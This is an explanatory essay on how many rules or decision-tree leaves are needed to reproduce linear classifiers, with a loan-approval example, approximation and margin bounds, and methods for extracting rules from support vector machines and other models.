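A tree is larger because it also needs leaves for refusals. Each approval leaf is a rule, so the tree needs at least C(n, k) approval leaves. The lender refuses anyone who fails at least n − k + 1 criteria, and the same argument applied to failed criteria shows that the tree needs at least C(n, k − 1) refusal leaves. The total is therefore at least C(n + 1, k). A tree that tests the criteria in a fixed order, and stops as soon as the decision is certain, has exactly that many leaves.

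| Model | Rules | Conditions per rule | Conditions in total | Leaves in a tree | Weights in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| At least 5 of 9 | 126 | 5 | 630 | 252 | 9 |
| At least 8 of 15 | 6,435 | 8 | 51,480 | 12,870 | 15 |

Every two extra criteria nearly quadruple the number of rules but add only two weights of 1 to the weighted sum. Most people could apply "at least 8 of 15" after hearing it once, so the length of the rule set comes from the format and doesn't indicate how difficult the policy is.

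In *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas* (2023), Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues trained an ordinary decision tree on data for "at least 3 of 5". It had 19 splits and so 20 leaves, the minimum. They also tried a format in which each line lists alternatives joined by "or" and all the lines must hold. Even with helper variables to shorten it, this version had 13 lines and 29 terms, compared with 30 conditions in the ten plain rules. The helper variables resemble the named concepts that slowed readers down in the alien experiments, so they probably wouldn't make the result easier to read. Rosenberg and colleagues' solution is to allow "at least k of these" as a building block, which is a different format from the rules counted here.

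Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, credit the minimum for approval rules to a 1954 theorem by Quine about the majority function, which outputs "yes" when more than half of the features are "yes". The theorem also shows that majority needs the most rules of all models in which an extra "yes" never turns an approval into a refusal. Any linear classifier with yes-or-no features becomes such a model after reversing the features with negative weights, so that "has missed payments", for example, becomes "has no missed payments". Therefore, no linear classifier with 15 such features can need more than 6,435 rules.

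Many linear boundaries need far fewer rules, because the count is largest when the weights are equal and the threshold is in the middle. "At least 1 of 15" takes 15 rules with one condition each, and "all 15" takes one rule. Unequal weights also reduce the count. If a steady job is worth 3 points, each of the other four criteria is worth 1, and approval takes 4 points, the lender needs five rules instead of ten: four that pair a steady job with one other criterion, and one that requires all four of the others. If the job is worth 5 points and approval takes 5, the lender needs only the rule "has a steady job".

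### What approximation saves

Explanations rarely have to be exact, so a small loss of fidelity might bring 6,435 rules down to a manageable number. In theory, the reduction is large. O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007), in *Approximation by DNF*, proved that for any fixed error below 50%, about 2^(c√n) rules are enough to approximate majority on n features, where c depends on the error, whereas an exact rule set needs nearly 2^n. They also proved that a better method could at most reduce the constant c.

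The rules in such a set can be random. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (Yang and Tan, 2020) gives a version in which each rule answers "yes" if w randomly drawn features are all "yes". It sets w to √n/ε, where ε is the target error up to a constant factor, and uses about 0.69 × 2^w rules. When exactly half of the features are "yes", any one rule has a 1 in 2^w chance of applying, and the chance that at least one applies is about 50%. Because each rule has so many conditions, a few extra "yes" answers push that chance close to 100%, and a few extra "no" answers push it close to zero. The rule set is therefore unreliable mainly for near-ties, which make up only about a share ε of all cases.

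This does little for a human reader. The construction only saves anything when √n/ε is smaller than n, which means more than about 100 features if ε is 10% and more than about 10,000 if ε is 1%. With 900 features and ε at 10%, each rule would have 300 conditions and there would be about 2^300 rules. That is vastly fewer than an exact set would need, but still far too many for a person to read.

The saving from random rules can be calculated directly for a small model. The figures below are averages for "at least 8 of 15", assuming every combination of answers is equally likely.

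| Random rules | Conditions per rule | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 16% |
| 300 | 6 | 11% |
| 1,650 | 7 | 7% |
| 6,435 (the full set) | 8 | 0% |

Cutting the rules from 6,435 to 60 makes the explanation much shorter, but it is still several times the length of the longest rule sets in the alien experiments, and it is now wrong about one case in six. Carefully chosen rules would do better than random ones. But 39% of all combinations have exactly seven or eight "yes" answers, so any accurate explanation has to distinguish seven from eight, which is hard to do with short rules.

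Approximation also doesn't help equally with every model. Blais and Tan point out that majority is the hardest function of its class to match exactly but far from the hardest to approximate. O'Donnell and Wimmer constructed another function of the same class for which even 99% agreement takes a number of rules that grows almost as fast as 2^n. Filmus and Minzer (2026), in *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture*, proved a more encouraging result for models in which, on average, few features could change the answer on their own. A decision list can come close to any such model with a limit on the conditions per rule that doesn't depend on the total number of features. However, the theorem doesn't limit the number of rules, and it is little use for majority, where the average number of features that could change the answer keeps growing as features are added.

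### Does a tree "shatter" the diagonal?

In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) warn against treating every decision tree as explainable. Their example is the boundary y = x, the same diagonal as in the loan model. They write that a tree learns this boundary by "shattering" a simple idea into so many rules that a person gets no more from them than from a neural network's weights.

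At 5% error that is an exaggeration. These five rules agree with the loan model for more than 95% of applicants, if the lender refuses anyone who meets none of them:

- savings above 0.09 and debt below 0.18
- savings above 0.27 and debt below 0.36
- savings above 0.45 and debt below 0.55
- savings above 0.64 and debt below 0.73
- savings above 0.82 and debt below 0.91

The minimum savings and the maximum debt rise together, so an attentive reader could guess that the lender compares the two. Nobody could learn as much by reading a neural network's weights.

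Sheh and Monteath are right, however, that the concept itself is missing. None of the five rules expresses the condition that savings must exceed debt, and a reader who takes the numbers literally will think that a debt of 0.18 is special. An applicant with savings of 0.20 and debt of 0.19 meets none of the rules, although the model approves the loan.

Their comparison becomes more reasonable as the number of rules rises. At 0.1% error, the same pattern is spread over 250 rules, and a tree-growing program may print its leaves in an order that hides it. With four features and 1% error, there are 5,488 leaves, and the limit on the fourth feature depends on the thresholds for the other three. A reader has little chance of working out the average that these thresholds approximate.

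## Checking whether a particular model will need that many

The counts for the loan models are based on an even spread of applicants. Real applicants are rarely spread so evenly, and the same model can need far fewer or far more rules depending on where they fall relative to the boundary.

### The same model with different applicants

Suppose the lender keeps the two-feature loan model, which approves anyone whose savings exceed their debt, and uses it in two towns.

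In the first town, people with more savings have less debt, and the two figures always add up to between 0.9 and 1.1. If applicants are spread evenly across that band, the single condition "savings above 0.5" agrees with the model for 97% of them. In the second town, people borrow against their savings, and debt is always within 0.1 of savings. Everybody is close to the diagonal, and a tree needs at least 53 leaves to bring the error down to 5%, compared with 10 when applicants are spread evenly over the whole square.

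A model needs fewer rules when there is a gap in the data around the boundary. If everyone's savings and debt differ by more than 0.1, the ten-leaf staircase makes no mistakes, because its steps stay within 0.1 of the diagonal. With a gap of 0.01, a staircase needs 100 leaves to make no mistakes.

### What a margin guarantees

In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) proved that a gap limits the size of a tree when there are many features. They scale every feature to run from −1 to 1 and scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to 1. The margin, g, is the smallest distance between any case's score and the threshold. For the loan model, this equals the smallest difference between savings and debt on the original scale, so a gap of 0.1 is a margin of 0.1.

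If the margin can be arbitrarily small, trees of a given size have no accuracy guarantee, even with two features. Moshkovitz and colleagues construct data that a straight line separates perfectly but on which every tree of a chosen size does barely better than guessing. In the loan example, this means placing groups of four applicants along the diagonal, two with slightly more savings than debt and two with slightly less. A split on savings or debt can divide only one group. Each undivided group falls into a single leaf, and whichever answer that leaf gives is right for exactly two of the four members. With 1,000 groups, the nine splits of a ten-leaf tree leave at least 991 groups undivided, so the tree classifies fewer than 51% of applicants correctly. In the original construction, the feature values grow without limit as groups are added. The groups can also fit inside the loan square if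 their members are close enough together, but the margin is then tiny.

For data with a margin of g, Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that a tree of size

(1/error)^O(1/g²)

is enough, however many features there are. Here O(1/g²) means at most some constant times 1/g². They also prove that a scorecard, in which conditions earn points towards a threshold, needs only O(log(1/error)/g²) conditions. Each condition in their scorecard is worth one point, and the answer is "yes" if at least half of the conditions hold.

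The proof depends on the fact that some single feature always predicts the answer better than chance. In the rule "at least 3 of 5 criteria", for example, each criterion has a weight of 1/5. An approved applicant meets at least three criteria and a refused one fails at least three, so at least three of the five criteria agree with the answer for every applicant. Each used alone, the criteria are therefore right for at least 60% of applicants on average, so at least one of them must be right for at least 60%. The margin g in this example is 0.2. In general, the best single condition is right for a share of at least (1 + g)/2, or as close to that as anyone wants when the features are numerical.

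This argument works for any mix of applicants, including those who reach a particular leaf of a half-built tree, so another split on a single feature will help there too. *On the Boosting Ability of Top-Down Decision Tree Learning Algorithms* (Kearns and Mansour, 1996) had already shown that a tree can accumulate such small gains until it reaches any desired accuracy. Moshkovitz and colleagues combined the two results. Unlike several earlier analyses of tree-growing programs, theirs does not assume that the features are independent.

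The result requires a linear boundary. If cases with different answers are far apart but no linear boundary separates them, the size of the tree needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. Moshkovitz and colleagues' example is essentially the even-number model that needed 16 rules for five features.

### How loose the guarantee is

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, give a similar bound with explicit constants. Combined with the (1 + g)/2 result, it guarantees a tree with a depth of about

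(2/g²) × ln(1/(2 × error))

The table shows what this means for an error of 5%.

| Margin | Guaranteed depth | Most leaves at that depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 524,288 |
| 0.2 | 116 | about 8 × 10^34 |
| 0.1 | 461 | about 6 × 10^138 |

"At least 3 of 5" has a margin of 0.2, so the formula allows a depth of 116. But a tree that tests five yes-or-no features never needs a depth above five, and 20 leaves are enough to match this model exactly. A tree with ten leaves and a depth of four exactly matches the loan model with a margin of 0.1, for which the formula allows a depth of 461.

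The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when there are very many features and the margin is wide. With 10,000 features and a margin of 0.9, a guarantee that 64 leaves are enough would be remarkable. With a small margin, the lender learns almost nothing from it. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the scorecard's limit, but it quadruples the exponent in the tree's limit.

The bound also depends on how the program chooses its splits, as Kearns and Mansour found. In their proof, Bressan and colleagues score each leaf by the square root of q(1 − q), where q is the share of approvals in that leaf. A program that uses another measure may have a weaker guarantee.

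### When a fixed depth is enough

Bressan and colleagues also proved that a model and a simple type of split, such as a comparison of one feature with one number, can be related in only three ways:

- For some data, trees with those splits cannot get arbitrarily close to the model. This happens with the loan model if the splits may test savings but not debt.
- Trees can get as close as anyone wants on any data, but no formula based on the error alone limits their depth. This is the loan model with splits on both features and no gap around the diagonal, since the groups of four can defeat a tree of any given depth.
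- One fixed depth is enough for all data and every error target. This is the loan model with a gap of a fixed width.

No model falls in between, for example by needing trees that keep getting deeper at a known, slow rate as the error target tightens. But a tree of fixed depth may still be far too large to read, and the theorem doesn't provide an efficient way to find it.

### Networks that imitate trees

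Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studies the reverse problem of imitating a tree with a neural network. The networks have one hidden layer of any width, but Kumar limits a measure of how much their score bends. Under that limit, no network can reproduce a tree's sudden jump from 0 to 1 with arbitrary accuracy.

The difficulty disappears if only the answers matter. Kumar constructs a smooth score that equals 1 inside a box and falls below 1 outside it. Checking whether the score reaches 1 gives exactly the same answers as the box, and the score's total bending is finite. If few cases lie near the edge of the box, the score is also close to the tree's output on average.

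The same distinction matters when a tree imitates a weighted sum. The ten-leaf loan tree gives the right answer for 95% of applicants, but it can assign at most ten different scores. It is therefore much less faithful for a lender who needs to rank applicants than for one who only needs to approve or refuse them.

### How trees do on real data

Moshkovitz and colleagues measured how close 13 public datasets were to being linearly separable. For each one, they estimated the largest share of cases that a linear boundary could classify correctly. The share was at least 90% for seven datasets, between 79% and 89% for three, and lower for the other three. They then trained ordinary trees and their own scorecards on the original data. The table shows six of the datasets, with averages over ten runs.

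| Dataset | Separable share | Share with commoner answer | Margin after removal | Tree: splits | Tree: accuracy | Scorecard: conditions | Scorecard: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 100% | 52% | 0.02 | 11 | 100% | 10 | 97% |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 65% | 0.0003 | 15 | 94% | 11 | 96% |
| Spam | 94% | 61% | 0.000002 | 154 | 92% | 6 | 79% |
| Bank marketing | 90% | 89% | 0.33 | 31 | 90% | 8 | 90% |
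| Census income | 84% | 76% | 0.001 | 414 | 83% | 6 | 81% |
| Diabetes | 77% | 65% | 0.0008 | 31 | 74% | 2 | 65% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that these datasets are approximately linearly separable. That seems generous for some of them. In the bank data, 89% of customers turned down the offer, so a separable share of 90% is barely better than what would remain after removing everyone who accepted.

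The margin is also a poor guide to the size of the tree. The mushroom data have a margin of 0.02, for which the explicit bound allows a depth of more than 11,000, yet a tree with 11 splits classified the test cases almost perfectly. The bank data have a much wider margin, but their tree is larger.

The scorecards were usually smaller than the trees. On the census data, a scorecard with six conditions came within two percentage points of the accuracy of a tree with 414 splits. But on spam the scorecard was 13 points less accurate than the tree, and on diabetes it did no better than always giving the more common answer.

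All of these models predicted recorded outcomes, which contain noise. The size of the trees therefore doesn't show how many leaves a tree would need to imitate a linear classifier trained on the same data.

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, trained small neural networks and reproduced the networks' answers in several ways, including with axis-parallel trees from a standard program called C5 and oblique trees from their own method, Extended C-Net. The table gives average results for five of their datasets.

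| Dataset | Axis-parallel: fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule | Oblique: fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | 99.95% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 99.96% | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Wall-following robot | 99.6% | 11.4 | 2.4 | 99.6% | 21.7 | 7.6 |
| Banknotes | 98.9% | 12.1 | 2.3 | 99.8% | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| Skin colour | 91.9% | 48.3 | 2.6 | 92.6% | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Balance scale | 84.6% | 19.0 | 2.9 | 97.5% | 9.2 | 7.3 |

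Nguyen and colleagues judged the occupancy and wall-following data to be closer to linearly separable than the skin and balance data. On both of the former, the axis-parallel trees matched the oblique ones while using far fewer conditions per rule, so rules can work well even when the boundary is linear. The occupancy rules have little more than one condition each, so a single feature must nearly determine the answer, as savings did in the loan model that gave debt a tenth of the weight of savings.

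On the balance data, by contrast, the axis-parallel trees were 13 percentage points less faithful than the oblique ones, the largest difference in the study. The task is to predict which way a scale tips from the weight and distance on each side, so a prediction has to trade off all four features against each other.

Nguyen and colleagues judged separability from plots of the two directions in which each dataset varies most. That method is unreliable for the balance dataset, which contains every combination of its four features exactly once. The dataset therefore varies equally in all directions, and the plot could look jumbled even if the boundary were a plane. Fitting a weighted sum and measuring its fidelity is a safer test.

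### A procedure for checking a model

Someone with access to the model can usually find out how expensive rules will be by trying them.

1. Collect the model's answers for several thousand realistic cases and set some of the cases aside for testing. Use these answers throughout, not the recorded outcomes.
2. Fit a weighted sum to the answers and measure its fidelity on the test cases. If the model is itself a weighted sum, skip this step.
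3. Fit trees with at most 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 leaves, and plot their fidelity against the number of leaves.
4. Read several of the longest paths in the largest tree and note which features keep returning.
5. Check how evenly the features share the weight, and count the cases whose scores are close to the threshold.
6. Add the weighted sum's score as an extra feature and fit the trees again.

The table shows how to read the results.

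| Result | Likely meaning | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A small tree reaches the required fidelity | Rules are cheap for these cases | One answer may be so common that always giving it does nearly as well |
| The sum fits well but the trees improve slowly | Several features trade off, and many cases are near the boundary | There may be too few cases to fit a larger tree |
| Neither the sum nor the small trees fit | The model is not close to linear, so a weighted sum won't solve the problem | The sum may only need a transformed feature, such as a logarithm |
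| Long paths keep returning to the same few features | Those features trade off against each other | One feature returning alone may only have a gradual or uneven effect |
| The tree shrinks sharply once it can use the sum's score | The weighted sum was the missing concept | The tree may be short only because its one split hides a long sum |

The curve from step 3 is the most useful result, because it directly measures how many leaves a given fidelity requires. Its slope also gives a rough idea of how many features matter. If two features share the weight and many cases lie near the boundary, doubling the number of leaves halves the error. With three features it removes about 29% of the error, and with four about 21%. If the curve reaches the required fidelity at eight leaves, rules are a reasonable choice even if the weights are evenly spread. If it is still rising slowly at 64 leaves and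 the weighted sum has 99% fidelity, more leaves are unlikely to produce a readable explanation.

A better tree-growing program may not produce a smaller tree. *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (2020) reports a result by Fiat and Pechyony that the usual greedy programs build the smallest possible tree that exactly matches a linear classifier. Moshkovitz and colleagues list that work among the analyses that assume independent features, so a more thorough search could still find a smaller tree when features are correlated.

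### Measuring the spread of weights

Raw weights depend on the units, so a weight on income changes if the lender switches from dollars to thousands of dollars. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation removes this problem. A simple measure of spread is then

(sum of absolute weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

This equals n when n features have equal weight and is close to 1 when one feature dominates. If all the features vary equally, it is 2.2 for the ten-feature loan model in which eight features had a weight of 0.01.

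The measure ignores the position of the threshold, which matters a great deal for yes-or-no features. Diakonikolas and Servedio use a measure that includes it in *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009). The influence of a feature is the share of cases in which flipping that feature changes the answer, and the total influence is the sum over all features. "At least 8 of 15" has a total influence of about 3.1, the highest possible for a linear classifier with 15 features. "At least 1 of 15" has weights that are just as even, but its total influence is below 0.001 because almost every combination qualifies.

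Diakonikolas and Servedio proved that, for a fixed error, a linear classifier can be replaced by one that uses a number of features at most proportional to the square of the original's total influence. This assumes that all combinations of answers are equally likely. The result limits the number of features in the new classifier, not the number of rules in a rule set, so a low total influence is encouraging, but the trees still have to be fitted.

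### When features are correlated

Correlation between features makes weights harder to interpret. If income and savings rise and fall together, the lender could move weight from one to the other and change very few of the model's answers. The weights might then look evenly spread even though a single condition on either feature would reproduce most of those answers.

Moshkovitz and colleagues point out a more extreme possibility, in which a feature has a weight of zero but predicts every one of the model's answers. A tree could then reach 100% fidelity with a single split on a feature the model never uses. The explanation would be short, faithful on the available data and wrong about how the model works. Changing only that feature in a few cases and rerunning the model can reveal this. If the answers never change, the tree is splitting on a stand-in for the features the model does use.

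Artificial cases can also give a false result if each feature is drawn separately, because that destroys the correlations between features. Such cases are useful when real records are scarce, since the model can label as many as necessary. But in the two towns, they would replace both narrow bands with an even spread over the square. The same ten-leaf tree would then seem right for both towns, although the first needs only two leaves for 95% fidelity and the second needs at least 53.

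## Turning a linear classifier into rules

A lender who wants rules instead of a weighted sum can calculate them from the weights, fit a decision tree to the model's predictions, or search for one rule that explains a single decision. In the two-feature loan model, a single rule can cover half of the approvals without a mistake, but with ten equally important features, the best such rule covers one approval in 512.

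### Calculating boxes from the weights

Fung and colleagues, who thought weighted sums were unintuitive even to experts, designed an algorithm that fills one side of a linear boundary with boxes. They described it in their patent application and reported tests of it in *Rule Extraction from Linear Support Vector Machines via Mathematical Programming* (2008), a chapter of Diederich's collection *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine is a classifier trained to leave a wide margin around its boundary. A linear one is a weighted sum with a threshold.

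The algorithm starts from a linear classifier that uses few features. Fung and colleagues train one by penalising both its errors and the sum of its absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Each remaining feature can add a condition to every rule, so dropping features helps considerably to keep the rules short. The later steps work on any linear classifier, so a lender who has to explain an existing one should skip the training step, which would produce a different model.

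Next comes a rescaling, after which every weight is positive, every feature runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 1. For the approval side of the loan model, this means measuring each feature from its most favourable value. Debt stays as it is, and savings become a shortfall, which is 1 minus savings. The model now approves a loan if

shortfall + debt < 1

and the point where both are zero is an applicant with full savings and no debt.

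The first rule is the largest box that stretches from this point to a corner on the boundary. Because the corner lies on the boundary, multiplying each side of the box by its feature's weight gives numbers that add up to 1. The volume of the box is the product of its sides, and a product of numbers with a fixed total is largest when the numbers are equal. With n features, each weight times its side must therefore be 1/n, which puts the corner at

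1/(n × weight)

on each axis. In the loan model both weights are 1 and n is 2, so the corner is at 0.5 on both axes. Translated back, the rule is "if debt is below 0.5 and savings are above 0.5, approve". Everybody inside the box has a lower total than the corner, so the rule is never wrong about the model's answer.

When a weight is small, the formula can put the corner beyond 1, where the feature's range ends. The earlier model, in which debt had a tenth of the weight of savings, approved a loan if savings − (0.1 × debt) > 0.45. After rescaling, the formula gives a limit of 0.275 for the shortfall and 2.75 for debt. The algorithm resets the debt limit to 1 and gives the remainder to the shortfall, raising its limit to 0.45. A debt limit of 1 excludes nobody, so the rule becomes "if savings are above 0.55, approve", which covers 90% of the approvals. With more features, the algorithm shares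 the remainder equally among the features still below 1 and repeats the correction if another limit exceeds 1.

The space outside the first box splits into n leftover regions that don't overlap. The first region contains the cases that break the first condition, the second contains those that meet the first condition and break the second, and so on. In the loan model, one region has debt of 0.5 or more, and the other has debt below 0.5 and savings of 0.5 or less. The algorithm rescales each region to a unit cube and finds the largest box there in the same way. This adds two rules:

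- if debt is at least 0.5 but below 0.75 and savings are above 0.75, approve
- if debt is below 0.25 and savings are above 0.25 but at most 0.5, approve

Each round halves the uncovered part of the approval side. The last column of the table is for a lender who treats "no rule applies" as a refusal.

| Rounds | Rules | Share of approvals covered | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
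| 2 | 3 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 15 | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 31 | 96.9% | 98.4% |

After each complete round, no other set with the same number of rules could cover more approvals without also covering a refusal. But because its rules must never be wrong, this algorithm needs at least 11 of them to reach 5% error, whereas five overlapping rules that sometimes approve the wrong person were enough.

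The algorithm skips regions that contain no data points and stops when its rules cover every point on the chosen side. It also stops at a maximum depth, which Fung and colleagues typically set below 20. That limit does little to keep the list short, because ten rounds could already produce 1,023 rules with two features and more than a billion with ten. A readable list therefore depends on the algorithm running out of uncovered points before it reaches the limit.

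To explain refusals as well, the lender reverses the signs of the weights and the threshold and runs the algorithm again.

### Covering people instead of volume

A large box is no use if it contains few applicants, so Fung and colleagues offer a second version that looks for the box containing the most data points. Because counting points exactly would make the problem hard to solve, they instead minimise a penalty for points outside the box, while keeping its corner on the boundary. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that ordinary software solves quickly.

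The chapter in Diederich also shows how to build a rule around a threshold that an expert already trusts. The expert fixes one or more limits and the algorithm computes the rest. If the lender insists on "debt below 0.2", the boundary allows savings as low as 0.2, so the rule becomes "if debt is below 0.2 and savings are above 0.2, approve". This rule covers 32% of the approvals instead of 50%, which may be acceptable for the sake of a threshold that people recognise.

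Fung and colleagues tested both versions on five datasets. The rule counts in the table are totals for both sides of each boundary. The percentages are out of the training points that the linear classifier classified correctly.

| Dataset | Features kept | Largest box: rules | Points covered | Most points: rules | Points covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules | 5 of 34 | 38 | 99% | 13 | 96% |
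| Breast cancer | 5 of 9 | 37 | 100% | 10 | 99% |
| Ionosphere radar | 6 of 34 | 30 | 100% | 9 | 96% |
| Heart disease | 6 of 13 | 32 | 94% | 18 | 94% |
| Authorship of the *Federalist* papers | 6 of 70 | 10 | 91% | 13 | 98% |

On four of the five datasets, choosing rules to cover as many data points as possible cut the number of rules by 44% to 73% and lowered coverage by at most about four percentage points. Extracting the rules for each side of a boundary took about a third of a second or less. One breast cancer rule had three conditions (cell size at most 3, bare nuclei at most 1 and normal nucleoli at most 7) and covered 383 of the 435 benign cases.

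These results are encouraging, but they come from an easy test. Fung and colleagues measured coverage on the same points they had used to place the boxes, so it could be lower for new patients. They shortened the lists by leaving out every rule that covered only one point. They also didn't compare their method with a decision tree or any other rule-finding method. The chapter's text implies 15 rules for the lung data, but its table gives 13.

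### Ten features

The datasets in that test had five or six features left, and their points were bunched together. If points are spread evenly instead, coverage falls sharply as features are added. Suppose all n features have equal weight and the boundary passes through the centre of the cube. The corner of the largest box is then at 0.5 on every axis, so the box fills 1/2^n of the cube, or 1/2^(n−1) of its side of the boundary.

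The chapter in Diederich includes a proof that each round covers at least n!/n^n of the volume still uncovered, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The table compares this guarantee with the first rule's coverage in the equal-weight model.

| Features | First rule's share of its side | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 22% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.04% |

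The next two rounds add little coverage for the ten-feature model. The second round adds ten rules, and the 11 rules together cover less than 1% of the approvals. The third adds up to 100 more, which raises coverage to at most 3.3%. The proof shows that coverage eventually approaches 100%, but it guarantees only that the uncovered volume will halve within about 1,900 rounds, and each round can have ten times as many rules as the one before.

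The algorithm also requires a flat boundary and access to the weights. Ren and Garcez (2008), in a report also called *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, removed both requirements. Their method takes two cases that the model classifies differently and repeatedly halves the distance between them until it reaches the boundary. It then searches for the largest box that starts there, and tests the box by running the model on points spread evenly inside it. They found 1,000 points suitable for their datasets, but a sample can miss a small part of the box where the model gives the other answer.

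### Fitting a tree to the model's answers

A surrogate tree is easier to produce, because any standard tree-growing program will do. As in the earlier check on how many leaves a model needs, the lender fits the tree to the model's outputs and measures its fidelity on held-back cases. Martens, Huysmans and colleagues describe this procedure in another chapter of the same collection. Recorded outcomes are a poor substitute for the model's outputs because they are noisy. Two similar borrowers may have had different outcomes, and the tree would grow branches to account for differences that are absent from the model's outputs.

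Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced Trepan, a program that grows a tree by querying the model for additional predictions. These are most useful deep in the tree, where each branch may contain only a few real records.

In *Eclectic Rule-Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, Barakat and Diederich (2005) instead used fewer cases, fitting a tree only to the support vectors, the training cases that determine where the boundary lies. They first relabelled these cases with the model's answers. On four medical datasets with linear classifiers, this produced one to three rules with a fidelity of 88% to 96%.

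These rule sets are attractively short, partly because there were few cases. For hepatitis there were 15 support vectors, too few to justify a large tree, and the result was one rule with one condition. The rule's 96% fidelity is also less impressive than it looks, because 48 of the 59 training patients had the same outcome, so always giving the more common answer might agree with the model nearly as often.

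In the loan model, a tree-growing program doesn't find the best four-leaf tree even with unlimited data. Many programs choose splits by Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the answers in each group are. Such a program first splits savings at 0.5 and then splits debt at about 0.32 and 0.68, while the best tree splits debt at 0.25 and 0.75. This lowers the fidelity slightly, from 87.5% to 86.6%.

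A more serious problem is that the program could just as easily have started with debt. The two features are interchangeable in this model, so changing a few applicants in the sample can change which comes first. Starting with debt produces a tree that splits savings at 0.32 and 0.68 instead. Both trees have a fidelity of 86.6%, but they make mistakes on different people, so they disagree on 27% of all applicants. For example, the first tree refuses an applicant with savings of 0.4 and debt of 0.35, while the second approves the same applicant.

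To detect this instability, which a single fidelity figure doesn't measure, the lender can fit several trees to different samples of cases and count how often their outputs differ.

### Searching for one rule for one decision

To find a rule for one case, the Anchors method of Ribeiro and colleagues starts with an empty rule, which covers every case. In each round it tries adding each condition that is true of the case in question, estimates the precision of each extended rule, and keeps the most precise ones for the next round.

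To avoid wasting model runs on clearly poor rules, the method keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each candidate's precision. It repeatedly samples only the rule that looks best and its closest competitor, and stops when the competitor's upper estimate is no more than a small margin above the best rule's lower estimate. Before accepting a rule, it continues sampling until the rule meets the precision target with sufficient confidence.

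Keeping several candidates is important because the most precise first condition may not lead to the rule that covers the most applicants. Suppose the applicant has savings of 0.8 and debt of 0.3, and the available thresholds are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The most precise single condition is "savings above 0.75", with a precision of 87.5%. A search that kept only this condition could reach 95% precision by adding "debt below 0.75", and the resulting rule would cover 18.75% of applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues keep ten candidates, so "savings above 0.5" remains after the first round even though its precision is only 75%. Combined with "debt below 0.5", it covers 25% of applicants.

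If the thresholds can take any value, a wider rule can meet the 95% target. "If savings are above 0.41 and debt is below 0.59, approve" has a precision of 95% and covers about 35% of all applicants. The search can't find this rule because its thresholds are restricted to quarters. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists as a limitation that Anchors has to cut numerical features into intervals first, which can create arbitrary thresholds. The institute also warns that the search may find no suitable rule if the precision target is too strict.

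Allowing a rule to be wrong occasionally increases its coverage far more when there are many features. In the ten-feature model, the largest box that is never wrong covers about 0.1% of all cases. If the corner moves from 0.5 to about 0.77 on every axis, the rule still has a precision of about 95% and covers about 7% of all cases, about 70 times as many. Most of the extra volume lies near the new corner, but the model's total is rarely as high as it is at the corner itself, because all ten features would have to be unfavourable at once.

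Ribeiro and colleagues measured coverage when they tested their method on three logistic regressions, linear classifiers that turn a weighted sum into a probability.

| Prediction | Average precision | Average coverage of one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 95.6% | 10.7% |
| Re-arrest after release from prison | 95.8% | 6.8% |
| Loan going bad | 99.7% | 28.6% |

One rule describes only part of a model, so Ribeiro and colleagues generate rules for many cases and pick a small set, each time adding the rule that covers the most cases not yet covered. For a more complex model that predicts re-arrests, a randomly chosen rule covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten rules selected this way covered about half.

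### How the rules fail

Every rule in a list can be correct while the list still misses applicants whom the model approves. In the loan model, someone with savings of 0.52 and debt of 0.51 gets the loan, but none of the first 31 rules from the algorithm of Fung and colleagues covers this person. A lender who treats the list as complete would wrongly reject them. The simplest check is to measure the share of approved applicants whom no rule covers, which is 3.1% here.

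Fung and colleagues suggest continuing the search in the region that contains the uncovered case. In this example, the sixth round finds a rule, but it requires savings between 0.516 and 0.531 and debt between 0.500 and 0.516. The rule covers about one applicant in 4,000, so its coverage figure immediately shows how narrow it is. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that a rule this narrow is useless as an explanation.

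They next suggest dropping the other rules and finding the largest box that contains the case. This often puts the case on the edge of its own rule. For the earlier applicant with savings of 0.95 and debt of 0.93, the widest rule capped debt at exactly 0.93. Any increase in debt takes this applicant outside the rule, although the model's decision would stay the same for an increase of almost 0.02. Comparing each feature of a case with the nearest threshold shows whether the case is on the edge.

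To fix this, Fung and colleagues prefer to draw the shortest line from the case to the boundary, put a corner of the box where the line ends, and size the box so that the case is at its centre. For savings of 0.95 and debt of 0.93, the corner is at 0.94 on both features, so the box covers savings from 0.94 to 0.96 and debt from 0.92 to 0.94. They also propose giving the rule a confidence score based on how many training cases it covers, whether those cases all have the same answer, how large the box is, and how far the case is from the boundary.

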